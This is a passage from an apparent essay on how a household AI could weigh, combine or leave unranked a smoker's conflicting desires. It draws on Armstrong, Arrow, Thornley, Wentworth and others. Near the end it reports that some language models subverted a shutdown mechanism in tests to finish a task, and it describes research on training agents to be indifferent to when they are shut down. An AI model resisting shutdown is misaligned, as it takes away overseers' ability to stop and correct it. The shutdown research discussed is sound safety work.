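He calls the function constructed because he doesn't think the brain contains a true one to discover. When he ranked the *Star Wars* films, he found that he had no ranking until he made one, and that he would have made a different one in another mood. The anecdote is slight evidence, but it shows how a person can have preferences between many pairs of options without having a complete ranking.

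This is also why Armstrong distrusts methods that keep refining a person's values until they are consistent. He imagines a version of himself who wants to be more compassionate and keeps creating more compassionate successors. The successors come to value insects as much as humans, then rocks as much as humans, and finally remove humans for damaging mountains. Each step satisfies the version before it. He therefore wants the result to stay close to the desires the person started with.

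### Weighing the smoker's desires

The smoker's craving scored the three actions 1 for stocking cigarettes, 0.4 for the locked box and 0 for removing them. The wish for health scored them 0, 0.7 and 1. If the craving has a weight of w and the wish for health has the rest, 1 − w, the totals are

stock = w

box = 0.4w + 0.7(1 − w) = 0.7 − 0.3w

remove = 1 − w

The box beats stocking if w, the craving's share of the weight, is less than 7/13, and beats removal if w is more than 3/7. It therefore beats both only when w is between about 43 and 54 per cent.

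| Weight on the craving | Stock | Box | Remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.33 | **0.60** | **0.67** |
| 1/2 | 0.50 | **0.55** | 0.50 |
| 2/3 | **0.67** | 0.50 | 0.33 |

At equal weights, the AI would lock the cigarettes in the box. These weights leave out the smoker's wish not to have the craving, which Armstrong treats as a meta-preference and uses to change the weights. If this wish halves the craving's weight, the ratio of craving to health becomes one to two, w falls to 1/3, and the AI removes the cigarettes. Armstrong expects such shifts to happen often. His default method would not especially favour wanting to be thin over wanting a slice of cake, but many people have a meta-preference for their long-term desires, which would shift the balance towards being thin.

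Halving is only one possible rule. In a worked example that Armstrong published later, a meta-preference subtracts its own weight from each preference it opposes. Suppose the craving and the wish for health each start with a weight of 1. A meta-preference with a weight of 0.25 would reduce the craving to 0.75, which makes w 3/7, so the box and removal tie. Any larger weight would make removal the better option, and a weight of 1 would eliminate the craving. If every meta-preference is at least as strong as the preferences it opposes, the result is the view that only endorsed desires count.

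Armstrong's approach does better than that view with Huck Finn. Huck condemns his sympathy for Jim, but the approach would still give the sympathy some weight unless his condemnation was strong enough to cancel it. The approach does worse with Watson's squash player, who has an urge to smash his opponent's face but sees nothing good in doing so, because it would give that urge some weight by default. Armstrong's example of a compromise is an altruist with murderous tendencies who does charity work and plays aggressive online games. That seems a sensible way for such a person to live, though Watson would say the games are a way of managing the murderous urge, which still deserves no weight.

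The results also depend on whether an AI can measure a meta-preference and a craving in the same units. A person may feel the craving most strongly at ten at night and the wish to be rid of it most strongly at breakfast. Armstrong's function describes a person at one moment or over a short interval. He suggests averaging over a period, but says a short one would give passing urges too much influence and a long one would leave more room for manipulation or drift.

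Armstrong argues that small errors in the weights shouldn't matter much, and the smoker's case supports him. If the correct weight on the craving is 0.45 and the AI uses 0.40, it will remove the cigarettes when it should have used the box. By the correct weights, removing them scores only 0.015 lower, because the two actions score almost the same near the weight at which the better action changes. But a powerful AI would have far more options. Armstrong discusses mixing two moral theories, one that maximises total happiness and one that maximises average happiness. He accepts that mixes of 45 to 55, 50 to 50 and 55 to 45 could lead to very different futures, and that each future would score very badly under the other two mixes. He hopes that with all of a person's preferences included, every such future would still be acceptable to the person. Adding up the preferences does not guarantee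 this, so he is making an assumption about what they contain.

### Whether adding desires produces a compromise

Armstrong says that if the AI weights contradictory preferences appropriately and adds them, any compromise will appear naturally from the sum. The box emerges as a compromise only because its scores are high enough. Suppose it had scored 0.4 for the craving and 0.5 for health, giving a total of 0.5 − 0.1w. It would beat stocking only if w were below 5/11 (about 0.45), and removal only if w were above 5/9 (about 0.56). No weight satisfies both conditions, so the AI would always choose either stocking or removal.

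With these scores, a coin toss between stocking and removal gives each desire an expected score of 0.5. The box gives the craving 0.4 and health 0.5, so it is worse than the coin toss for the craving and no better for health. A weighted sum selects a middle option only if that option improves on some gamble between the extremes, which here means that its two scores must add up to more than 1. Someone who accepts the axioms of expected utility may see no fault in this, because by those axioms the box is a poor compromise. But a smoker might reasonably prefer a moderate arrangement every night to having an AI toss a coin between stocking and removal.

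The mathematician John Nash proposed a different rule for bargaining in 1950. It picks the option with the largest product of the two sides' gains over a fallback, which is what each side gets if they fail to agree. If the fallback is 0 for both desires and coin tosses are not allowed, stocking scores 1 × 0, removal scores 0 × 1 and the box scores 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2. The box wins because stocking and removal each leave one desire with nothing. If the AI could toss a coin between stocking and removal, the product would be 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, and the coin toss would win.

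Nash's rule also has the advantage that units don't matter. Doubling all the health scores would double every product and leave the winner the same. However, the rule requires a fallback, which is the outcome if the desires fail to agree, and it is hard to say what that would be within one person. Setting the fallback at 0 for both desires is artificial, since no action gives both their worst score. If the fallback were a cupboard already stocked with cigarettes, no alternative would satisfy the craving equally well, so the rule would leave the cigarettes in the cupboard.

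Armstrong doesn't always use a sum either. For some preferences about what kind of person to be, he considers a smoothed minimum, which gives an option roughly the lowest of its scores. A strict minimum would give the box 0.4 and both extremes 0, so it would also select the box. But the scores don't determine whether to use a sum, a product or a minimum, and that choice affects how far the AI protects the weaker desire.

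### Putting desires on one scale

Suppose the household AI can also arrange an unlimited supply of cigarettes. This would satisfy the craving no better than a stocked cupboard, so it scores 1 for the craving. It is much worse for health, where it scores −1. If the AI now rescales each desire to run from 0 for its worst option to 1 for its best, the craving's scores stay the same, but the gaps between the health scores shrink by half.

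| Action | Craving | Health, rescaled | Total at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited supply | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Stock | 1 | 0.5 | **0.75** |
| Box | 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.625 |
| Remove | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

Before the unlimited supply was an option, the AI would have used the box. Now it stocks cigarettes, even though the smoker's desires haven't changed and the AI doesn't choose the unlimited supply. It wouldn't choose that supply at any weights that gave health some influence, because stocking cigarettes satisfies the craving just as well and is better for health. Anyone who could add terrible options to the list could therefore weaken the influence of the wish for health without mentioning it.

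Other scales have the same problem. *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* describes a scale from worst to best and the one Armstrong was using, from average to best. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues for equalising the variance, a measure of how widely the scores are spread, because this most plausibly gives each side an equal say. If the average and variance are calculated from only the listed actions, each counted once, the scales give the craving the following shares of the weight, measured in the original units.

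| Scale | With three actions | With the unlimited supply added |
|---|---|---|
| Worst to best | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Average to best | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Equal variance | 0.50 | 0.64 |

The box wins between 0.43 and 0.54, so on all three scales the AI switches from the box to stocking. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* says that this kind of failure always occurs with the methods it studies. An AI could reduce the effect by calculating the scale over every possible outcome, not just those on today's list, but it would then have to decide which outcomes are possible and how much each counts towards the average.

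The methods also differ in how well they resist dishonesty. The comments on *Best utility normalisation method to date* discuss a random dictator, a procedure that picks one of the utility functions at random and follows it. Nobody gains by lying under this procedure, but according to the comments, people can gain by lying when a weighted sum uses the random dictator to set its scale. This matters within one person if Dai's model is accurate, because the conscious part answers all the questions and could sincerely overstate its own side.

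Armstrong's best answer is that the scale should come from what he calls the person's mental exchange rate between preferences. If the smoker judged a point of craving to be worth a point of health on the original scores, the unlimited supply would total 0 and the box would still win with 0.55, so adding an option would make no difference. But this requires the smoker to have a steady exchange rate, and a smoker who wants opposite things at breakfast and at ten may have a different rate at each time.

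### Arrow's theorem inside one person

One way to avoid scales would be to use only how each desire ranks the options. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a limit on methods that combine the rankings of a group of people in this way. He set three modest conditions. The method must produce a complete and transitive ranking whatever rankings the people have. If everyone prefers one option to another, the method must rank it higher. Its ranking of any two options must depend only on how people rank those two, a condition known as independence of irrelevant alternatives. Arrow showed that when there are at least three options, any method that meets all three conditions makes one person a dictator, whose preferences prevail whatever the others want.

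In 1986, the economists Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause applied the theorem to a single decision-maker, with the person's desires taking the place of the voters. Their paper is named after Goethe's Faust, who complains that two souls live in his breast. The diner's majority rule produced a circle because it meets all the conditions except transitivity.

Two desires are enough to show how a dictator emerges. Suppose the method follows health whenever the desires disagree about the box and stocking. Suppose also that health ranks the box first, stocking second and removal third, while the craving ranks stocking first, removal second and the box third. The method then puts the box above stocking, as health does, and stocking above removal, as both desires do. By transitivity, it must put the box above removal, although the craving ranks them the other way. By independence, it must follow health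 on that pair whenever the desires disagree in this way. The same reasoning extends to every other pair, so the method always follows health.

A dictator in Arrow's sense is less worrying among one person's desires than among a country's citizens. The previous two views in effect accept one, since they give the final say to either the desires a person endorses or the system that plans. Anyone who thinks that every desire counts has to rule out a dictator and drop one of Arrow's other conditions.

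The philosopher Susan Hurley argued in the 1980s that the requirement to handle every possible set of rankings should not apply within one person. An act is kind because of what it is like, so we can't keep the acts the same and suppose that their ranking by kindness changes. Her objection applies to the argument above, which imagines a wish for health under which a stocked cupboard ranks above an empty one. The objection is strong for criteria such as health or price but weaker for desires, which can change while the options stay the same. A designer who writes one rule for many households also needs it to handle whatever desires the people in them have.

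Comparing the strengths of desires is another way to avoid Arrow's result, but only if the strengths are on a common scale. The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the result still holds if a method uses how strongly each person prefers one option to another but can't compare these strengths between people. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) weakened Arrow's conditions and derived a unique method for groups, which scales each person's utilities from 0 to 1 before adding them. They accept that this method violates independence. The example of the unlimited supply of cigarettes illustrates the problems this violation can cause.

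The philosopher Gregory Kavka argued in 1991 that a person with several conflicting values faces much the same problem as a society. He was questioning the natural assumption that a single person has an easier task than a group because one mind feels both desires and can tell which is stronger. The smoker does have some advantage over a society, since people make trade-offs between their own desires every day. With Gul and Pesendorfer's model, one can even recover a common scale from the smoker's choices between homes with and without cigarettes. But the smoker makes those choices in the morning, so using that scale lets the morning self decide how much weight the evening's craving gets.

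### Whether people can say how to combine their desires

Charlie Steiner, who works on similar problems, liked the agenda more than most proposals for learning human values, but in *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* he doubted that its parts would be as easy to build as to describe. To learn a partial preference, the AI has to work out both what the person prefers and the mental model they used to make the comparison. That may already require a good general understanding of how people think, so much of the difficulty could be hidden in this first step.

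Steiner was also wary of relying on what people say about how to combine their desires, because they often say things that would be disastrous if an AI acted on them. A smoker might say that cravings should count for nothing, without considering that this includes the craving for food. He thought the agenda repeatedly relied on people's answers to isolated questions, when the AI should instead build a consistent model of the person.

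Steiner's broadest objection draws on what AI researchers call the bitter lesson. For years, people tried to make computers recognise images by designing the features and reasoning steps by hand, but much larger models with more computing power and fewer designed parts worked better. Steiner thought that Armstrong's categories of preference might likewise prove worse than a less designed approach. Armstrong replied in the podcast that the lesson applies where researchers can check the results. They can tell whether a program has won a game or recognised a picture, but they have no correct utility function to compare with the AI's. He therefore added some rules by hand to prevent disasters, such as an oversimplified set of values. That is a good reason to have some rules, but it doesn't show that Armstrong chose the right ones.

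A commenter suggested that the AI could look for cases where plausible readings of a person's values disagree, and ask about those. The smoker might face few such cases. Steiner was concerned about the distant future, where he expected people to give contradictory and poorly considered answers.

Armstrong's later research focuses on this problem of extending concepts to new situations. In a test he describes in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview, an AI learns from pictures of smiling people labelled "happy" and unsmiling people labelled "sad". It then sees pictures in which the word doesn't match the face. A good system should notice that its goal could now mean two things and produce both interpretations. Nicotine without smoke might similarly separate the smoker's craving from the cigarette. Armstrong still denied that people have a single well-defined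 utility function. He also said nobody knew whether to extend ordinary preferences first and fit them to the meta-preferences, or start with the meta-preferences, and that researchers would have to find out by experiment. In 2019 he had proposed settling the meta-preferences first.

### Meta-preferences about themselves

That procedure works from the top down, and each meta-preference may refer only to preferences below it. Some meta-preferences break this rule because they also apply to themselves. The wish for a simple moral system is itself simple, so it could increase its own weight, and the wish for complex values is also simple, so it could reduce its own weight.

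In an invented example, a meta-preference has a weight of 1 and requires every simple preference, itself included, to lose as much weight as the meta-preference currently has. Applying it once reduces its own weight to 0. It then has no effect, so its weight returns to 1, and the calculation alternates between 0 and 1 forever. A weight of 1/2 would be stable, because 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, but the AI would have to solve for it directly. Armstrong thinks formal paradoxes like this are solvable.

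Armstrong is more worried about people's dislike of being told what they value. A smoker may accept every step of the calculation and still object when the AI announces the result, because it came from a machine. Armstrong compares this preference to a self-referential statement in logic, since it amounts to rejecting any utility function that the procedure produces. He expects almost everyone to have it to some degree, and says he has no way to capture it within the system. He suggests involving people in constructing the function so that they are more willing to accept the result, and even considers having the AI steer them towards it.

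### Comparisons the person has never made

Armstrong also found a fault in the addition itself. In *Toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences*, equally strong partial preferences rank A above B and C, and B above C, D and E. Each preference adds half a point to the better outcome and subtracts half a point from the worse. A wins two comparisons and ends with 1 point. B wins three and loses one, the direct comparison with A, but it also ends with 1 point because it appears in more comparisons.

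His replacement treats each preference as a target for the difference in utility between two outcomes, and chooses the utilities that minimize the squared errors. With B set at 0, A gets 2/3, C gets −2/3, and D and E each get −1. If the diner's circular preferences are equally strong, the method gives all three options the same utility.

*Full toy model for preference learning* tries this on an imaginary robot that sorts red cubes and blue eggs. The robot prefers a cube in the right bin to one in the wrong bin with a strength of 20. It prefers the right bin to the floor, and the floor to the wrong bin, with a strength of 12 each. These strengths can't all be exact, because the two gaps of 12 add up to 24, not 20. The method puts the right bin 10.46 above the floor and the wrong bin 10.46 below it. The figure for eggs is lower, at 8.60, because the robot cares about them less. The robot also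 has a meta-preference for treating cubes and eggs alike, which moves each strength by 1 towards equality. The same formula then gives about 9.84 for cubes and 9.22 for eggs.

The model is weakest when a comparison is missing. The robot dislikes every step that an egg takes along a conveyor belt, but has no preference between an egg on the belt and an egg on the floor. The method fills the gap by giving the two groups of outcomes the same average, so an egg at the start of the belt scores +2, as if the robot liked having it there. Armstrong calls these values very odd and gives the robot a meta-preference that removes them. *Toy model #6*, one of the shorter posts that led up to the full model, proposes making a person's own rationality an explicit part of resolving conflicting partial preferences, using one-step hypotheticals.

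A smoker could leave the same gap by comparing evenings with each other, and states of their lungs with each other, but never an evening's smoking with the state of their lungs. The AI could ask them to make that comparison, but asking might create a preference they didn't have before. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes the deeper objection that utility functions neglect the possibility that some values are incommensurable, meaning they have no common measure. If this is true of the craving and the wish for health, there is no exchange rate for the AI to learn, and any weight it uses will come from its designers.

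## The view that the conflict should be left unranked

If the craving and the wish for health have no common measure, the household AI could keep the two desires separate. It would rank one action above another only where the desires agree, and otherwise leave the actions unranked. This means dropping completeness, the axiom that for any two options, either one is better or they are equally good. The game theorist Robert Aumann, who worked out a utility theory without completeness in 1962, thought it perhaps the most questionable of the axioms.

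### Several utility functions in place of one

Aumann showed that a utility function can still describe incomplete preferences, but only in one direction. If a person prefers one option to another, the preferred option gets the higher number. But a higher number doesn't always mean a preference, because the function also has to give numbers to options that the person doesn't rank against each other. Many functions fit the same person, and the only pairs they order differently are the ones the person doesn't rank.

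In 2004, the economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok dropped completeness from von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and proved that a set of utility functions can represent preferences that satisfy the rest. One lottery is at least as good as another if and only if every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility, so two lotteries are unranked when the functions disagree about which is better.

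For the smoker, the set could contain the craving's scores and the health scores. Between any two of stocking, locking and removing, one scores better on the craving and the other on health, so all three are unranked. The AI can exclude an action only if another is at least as good on both scores and better on one. It can exclude an unlimited supply of cigarettes because stocking satisfies the craving equally well and does less harm. If it could toss a coin, it could also exclude the worse version of the box, which lost to a coin toss between stocking and removal.

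This approach needs no normalisation. When the AI added up weighted scores, just making an unlimited supply available could cause it to switch from the box to stocking. Here the extra option changes nothing, because stretching or shrinking a desire's scores never changes which option scores highest on that desire.

The drawback is that the rule excludes very little. But a smoker who can't give an exact exchange rate may still be able to give a range, which narrows the set. Suppose they are sure the craving deserves between a third and a half of the weight. The box beats stocking at every weight in that range, so the AI can rule out stocking. Removal beats the box only when the craving's weight is below 3/7, so removal and the box remain unranked.

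### How a gap differs from a tie

The philosopher Ruth Chang is known for arguing that unranked options need not be equally good, because a small improvement to one may still leave them unranked. *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), a widely debated post by Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who works on AI safety, illustrates the idea with a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone may be unable to rank them, and still be unable to if the egg comes with an extra dollar. If the two were equally good, the extra dollar would make the egg the better option, just as adding a dollar to one of two ten-dollar pots would make that pot better.

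A smoker who is torn between a stocked cupboard and an empty one probably has no ranking of the two. A one-pound voucher for keeping the cupboard empty would not end the struggle, although an AI that recorded a tie would predict that it would.

A sceptic can say that the smoker has a ranking but doesn't know what it is. Someone unsure which of two distant hills is higher would still be unsure if one of them grew by a centimetre. That explanation works best for unfamiliar options, though, and a person who has smoked for twenty years and tried to quit five times knows both options well.

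In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a defence of the standard axioms, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson accepts the same test. He argues that if every tiny change closed a gap in the ranking, the gap would make no practical difference and we might as well call it a tie.

### A committee with vetoes

The AI researcher John Wentworth proposed in 2019 that we think of a mind with incomplete preferences as a committee of subagents, parts modelled as agents with their own goals. In his example, one member cares only about getting pepperoni on the pizza, and the other only about getting mushrooms. The committee changes its pizza only if neither member objects. It will trade plain cheese for either topping, and either topping for both together, but it won't swap pepperoni for mushrooms or mushrooms for pepperoni.

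No single utility function over toppings describes this behaviour, since a maximiser that preferred pepperoni would give up mushroom to get it, and an indifferent one would swap either for the other if paid a penny. Yet nobody can exploit the committee by leading it through a cycle of trades, because it refuses the first trade. Wentworth argued that some committee of this kind can represent any preferences over a finite number of options, as long as they contain no cycles. If each of the diner's three criteria had a veto, burger, fish and beans would be unranked instead of forming a cycle.

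He also conjectured that people really are built somewhat like this, but the mathematics shows only that a person with acyclic preferences behaves as if there were a committee. Other researchers pointed out that people who speak of a mind's parts usually mean something more substantial. A veto also seems too strong a power to assign to a craving, because people sometimes resist their cravings.

### Selling someone their own cupboard

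The standard objection is that a person with gaps in their preferences can end up paying for nothing. Suppose the smoker's cupboard is empty. A neighbour offers free cigarettes, and the AI accepts on the smoker's behalf, because a stocked cupboard and an empty one are unranked. The next day a firm offers to take the cigarettes away for five pounds. The AI accepts again, because a stocked cupboard is also unranked against an empty one with five pounds less. The cupboard is empty again, and the smoker has lost five pounds. Philosophers call such a series of offers a money pump.

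The smoker's preferences permit both trades but require neither. *There are no coherence theorems* therefore suggests a rule against choosing anything worse than an option one has already turned down. When the AI took the cigarettes, it turned down an empty cupboard that would have cost nothing. An empty cupboard that costs five pounds is worse, so the AI must refuse the firm's offer and keep the cigarettes.

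Thornley shows that the rule doesn't force the AI into choices it disprefers, if the AI knows what offers are coming, can predict its own later choices and has transitive strict preferences. Such an AI moves on to a later choice only if at least one of the outcomes there is no worse than anything it is giving up. Suppose the rule barred the AI from one outcome because it was worse than something the AI had turned down, and so pushed it towards another that was worse still. By transitivity, both would be worse than what it had turned down, so it would not have moved on.

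Gustafsson builds a money pump that works even on people who try to be careful. For the smoker, it would consist of four offers in a fixed order. Accepting any offer ends the series. A smoker who refuses all four has an empty cupboard and pays nothing.

1. Keep the cupboard empty and pay £1.
2. Keep the cupboard empty and pay £2.
3. Take cigarettes for free.
4. Take cigarettes and pay £1.

A careful chooser reasons backwards from the fourth offer, where cigarettes for £1 and an empty cupboard for free are unranked, so they might choose either. Refusing the third offer therefore risks paying £1 for cigarettes and can't lead to anything they prefer to free cigarettes, so they would accept it. The second offer is then a choice between an empty cupboard for £2 and free cigarettes, which are also unranked. Refusing the first offer therefore risks paying £2 for an empty cupboard and can't lead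 to anything they prefer to an empty cupboard for £1. So they pay the £1, although they could have kept the cupboard empty for free.

Thornley's rule blocks this pump too. Someone who follows it won't pay £2 for an empty cupboard after refusing to pay £1 for it, and won't pay for cigarettes after refusing them for free. Knowing this, they can safely refuse the first offer. Gustafsson's argument depends on excluding such rules. He assumes that a choice should depend only on the options still available, and treats options already given up as a sunk cost.

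That is usually good advice, but it has less force here, because under the rule past choices matter only where the person's preferences leave the decision open. It also matters whether the question is what rationality demands or what a machine will do. A designer can easily give an AI a record of the offers it has refused. Some critics reply that an AI following the rule gradually completes its preferences, because each refusal settles another comparison. They are right, but the preferences it ends up with depend on where it started. If the cupboard had been stocked at first, the same rule could have led the AI to refuse to buy back the cigarettes, instead of refusing to pay for their removal.

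### Whether anything requires complete preferences

This dispute stems from a common argument in AI safety that any sufficiently advanced AI will behave as if it maximised expected utility, because otherwise others could exploit it. If that were true, a household AI with gaps in its preferences would be a temporary design at best. Writers often say that "coherence theorems" prove it, but Thornley examined the theorems they cite and found that none does. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about exploitation. Dutch book arguments show that people with incoherent degrees of belief can be led to accept bets that are sure to lose, but these arguments put no limits on preferences. The complete class theorem is about avoiding dominated policies, meaning those that do worse in some circumstances and better in none, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

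One critic offered to supply the missing theorem. Whenever an agent can't compare two goods, the critic would swap them in whichever direction helped build a money pump, and the agent, having no preference, would presumably not object. This argument treats an inability to compare two goods as indifference between them, but Wentworth's committee objects to every such swap.

Thornley seems right that no theorem requires completeness, but training could still push AI systems towards it. *Revealed Rationality* (2026), a paper on testing language models against the axioms of decision theory, cites a 2025 study by Mazeika and colleagues in which larger models mostly satisfied the axioms of expected utility. This is some evidence that training has that effect. But a test in which the model has to pick one of two options will reveal a gap in its preferences only if the researchers also check whether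 adding a small bonus to one option changes the answer.

### A deal between the subagents

Wentworth later came to doubt his committee model. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argue that his earlier post, *Why Subagents?*, overlooked contracts. They credit the idea to a colleague, Nate, who persuaded Wentworth that the committee's members would do better by agreeing to waive some of their vetoes.

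In their example, John and David share a pizza and receive random offers to replace it. They score the three toppings that the argument depends on as follows.

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni. They could agree that John will sometimes allow the first move and David the second, with the probabilities set so that they eat anchovy as often as before. Suppose that without a deal they would have mushroom on 40 evenings out of 100, anchovy on 30 and pepperoni on 30. If the deal turns ten mushroom evenings into anchovy and ten anchovy evenings into pepperoni, they have mushroom on 30 evenings, anchovy on 30 and pepperoni on 40. Each gains an average of 0.1 points an evening.

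Wentworth and Lorell show that a deal like this is possible whenever a system prefers one option to another and can't rank a third against either of them. When no such set of three options is left, a utility function can represent the preferences. They conclude that a system with incomplete preferences has a reason to complete them, much as bargaining between desires would produce a single winner. If they are right, a household AI with one part that serves the craving and another that serves health might merge the two by itself, with weights that neither the smoker nor the designer chose.

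They list several weak points in their model. It assumes that the members think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. If the members did think ahead while trading, each topping's value would depend on what it could be traded for later. That value would change over time and with new information, so the contract would have to be a policy instead of a fixed ranking. The members must also expect the same offers, or they may not agree on the probabilities.

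Part of the gain also comes from how the committee handles the gaps in its preferences. It refuses every trade between unranked options, so it gets stuck on mushroom. An agent that sometimes accepted such trades, while following Thornley's rule, could go from mushroom to anchovy and then to pepperoni without a contract. A contract could still help, because the agent wouldn't reliably make both trades and might just as easily go from anchovy back to mushroom.

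It is also unclear how one person's desires could make a contract. John and David can hold each other to an agreement for years, but there is no such agreement between a smoker's craving at ten at night and the desire to quit.

### Whether people have goals at all

Treating a person as a committee assumes that each part has preferences, and Scott Alexander doubted in 2011 that urges do. He thought that a dieter with a strong urge to eat a cookie in front of them would feel no urge to press a button that teleported a cookie from the shop to their stomach, and would happily press a button that removed the urge. A child who wants to be an astronaut would press a button that made him one and avoid a button that took away the wish. Alexander concluded that the dieter's urge is a tendency and not a preference, because it doesn't steer towards the same result when circumstances change. On this view,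 negotiating with the urge would be like negotiating with a tornado, which destroys towns without wanting to.

He was only slightly less critical of the conscious mind, which understands what a preference is, but people often fail to act on the preferences they sincerely profess. On this account, we often attribute goals to things because doing so helps us predict them. A player can predict a computer opponent's moves in a strategy game by supposing that it wants to win, even though the program is only running its code.

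If Alexander is right about the craving, the AI should not give it a column of scores, and the smoker's conflict would largely disappear. But his two buttons can give different results. A smoker who runs out and plans a trip to the petrol station is still pursuing a cigarette after circumstances have changed considerably, yet the same smoker may gladly press the green button. That button tests whether the person would keep the desire, so it measures endorsement and has the problems of letting the reflective part judge its own case. The red button is the better test of whether something is a goal, and many cravings would pass it.

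One commenter objected that if people fail to meet some definition of having goals, such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, we can discard the definition. That is a fair answer to the claim that people have no goals, but it doesn't help someone who needs a utility function.

### Serving a role instead of a preference

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton, accepts that people care about things but denies that preferences are the basic unit. On their view, people construct preferences from reasons and values when they face a choice. A smoker may value pleasure, independence, their children and keeping their word, and has to work out how these bear on tonight's cigarette. Sometimes they decide on a trade-off. At other times the values stay incommensurable, and there is no trade-off for a number to measure.

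Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore think that learning a single reward function makes sense only for narrow tasks in which people are willing to put their values on one scale. In other cases, they suggest modeling the person with several objectives or partial rankings. They think the AI should follow the standards of its social role, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate those standards. They offer this as a research agenda and say they aren't trying to prove any one thesis decisively.

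A good human assistant doesn't need to calculate weights for conflicting desires to shop for someone who is trying to quit drinking. They might mention yesterday's resolution once, without lying about what is in the bag or pouring the whisky down the sink. These norms also give the AI a reason to respect the person that doesn't depend on guessing what they most deeply want.

But the norms still have to cover the smoker's conflicting instructions at breakfast and at ten. A norm of following the latest instruction usually favours the craving, while a norm of keeping to standing instructions until the person cancels them in a calm moment usually favours health. A nurse and a barman owe the smoker different things, so the choice of role largely determines which desire the assistant serves. Unlike a hidden weight, a norm is something people can see, argue about and agree to beforehand, and the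 smoker could pick which kind of assistant to have.

### What the AI does with unranked options

Even if a gap in the ranking describes the smoker accurately, the cupboard will still either contain cigarettes tonight or not. The AI could leave the cupboard as it is, ask the smoker, or choose arbitrarily.

Wentworth's committee keeps things as they are. The AI would leave a cupboard stocked with cigarettes stocked and an empty one empty. This doesn't rank one above the other, because the result depends on the starting point. In any particular house, however, it has the same effect as siding with whichever desire the cupboard already satisfies. "As things are" is also ambiguous, because cigarettes run out as people smoke them. It could mean a house that always has cigarettes, in which case the AI buys more, or the cupboard's current contents, in which case it doesn't.

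Asking the person seems more respectful. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) examines when an AI has reason to ask. The AI learns a person's utilities from a list of their choices, then acts without asking, does nothing or leaves the decision to them. If the person chooses without error, leaving the decision to them is never worse. If the person makes mistakes, the AI will defer only if it is uncertain about what they want. In 1,000 simulations with 30 error-prone choices each, an AI that kept only its best estimate of the person's utilities never deferred, while versions that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did.

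Forcing people to choose undermines this. Benavoli and colleagues point out that someone who must pick between incomparable options may pick differently each time, and will then look error-prone to the AI, which weakens its reason to defer. They note that the usual method of training language models has this flaw because it requires people to say which of two answers is better, without letting them say they can't compare them.

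Suppose the AI asks the smoker a hundred times whether to remove the cigarettes, and the smoker says yes fifty times. The standard formula in inverse reinforcement learning would assign exactly the same utility to stocking the cigarettes and removing them, so the AI would expect a price cut of one penny to decide the choice. But the smoker may not have meant that the two options are equally good. Benavoli and colleagues also suggest that a person under pressure to choose may combine their conflicting utilities with a weight that they never state. If that weight shifts during the day, an AI that asks only at breakfast will get answers that mostly reflect the wish for health. If the AI lets the smoker answer "I can't compare them", it gets an honest answer but still has to decide whether to remove the cigarettes.

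Benavoli and colleagues propose giving an AI a strict order of priority, in which obeying an instruction to shut down outweighs any amount of success at its task. This violates the continuity axiom rather than completeness. A household AI could likewise put the smoker's explicit instructions above everything it has inferred. This would work well as long as those instructions didn't conflict with each other.

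Arbitrary choice has had the most experimental work, because it might help keep AI systems from resisting shutdown. Some language models have subverted a shutdown mechanism in tests to finish a task, and Thornley wants agents that don't care when they are shut down. *The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) proposed training an AI to have no preference between any two courses of events in which shutdown comes at different times. It would still have preferences between courses of events with the same shutdown time, so it could do useful work. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) argues that this and some further conditions would make the AI neutral about when shutdown comes. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) describes a training method that gives the agent less reward if it keeps choosing the same shutdown time. The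 agent then does best by varying the shutdown time at random and working efficiently whichever time it gets.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reports that Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents this way in gridworlds, simple games played on a board of squares, where the agents could press a button to delay shutdown. The agents learned to be nearly as useful as possible and to choose each possible length with nearly equal probability. This suggests that designers can train an AI to leave some options unranked and choose randomly between them, though a small game is weak evidence about systems that can plan around their training.

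Random choice suits shutdown because the designers want the AI not to care about the timing. The smoker, however, cares a great deal about both smoking and quitting. If an AI tossed a coin each day to decide whether to stock cigarettes or remove them, the smoker would have cigarettes on about half of their evenings, which would serve both desires poorly.

The odds of a random choice also depend on how the options are listed. If the AI picks at random from stocking cigarettes, locking them away and removing them, it stocks them a third of the time. If the list has separate entries for stocking two brands, it stocks cigarettes half the time, and whoever wrote the list has given the craving more influence without assigning it a weight.

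## Whether people side consistently with one of their own desires

If the smoker consistently sides with one of the two desires, a household AI doesn't have to weigh them or leave them unranked. For example, if the smoker disowns the craving at breakfast, at ten at night and again the next morning, the AI can serve the wish for health and treat the craving as an obstacle. But if the smoker endorses each desire while it is strong, asking which one they endorse won't settle the conflict, because the answer will change with the stronger desire. That strengthens the case for weighing the desires or leaving them unranked.

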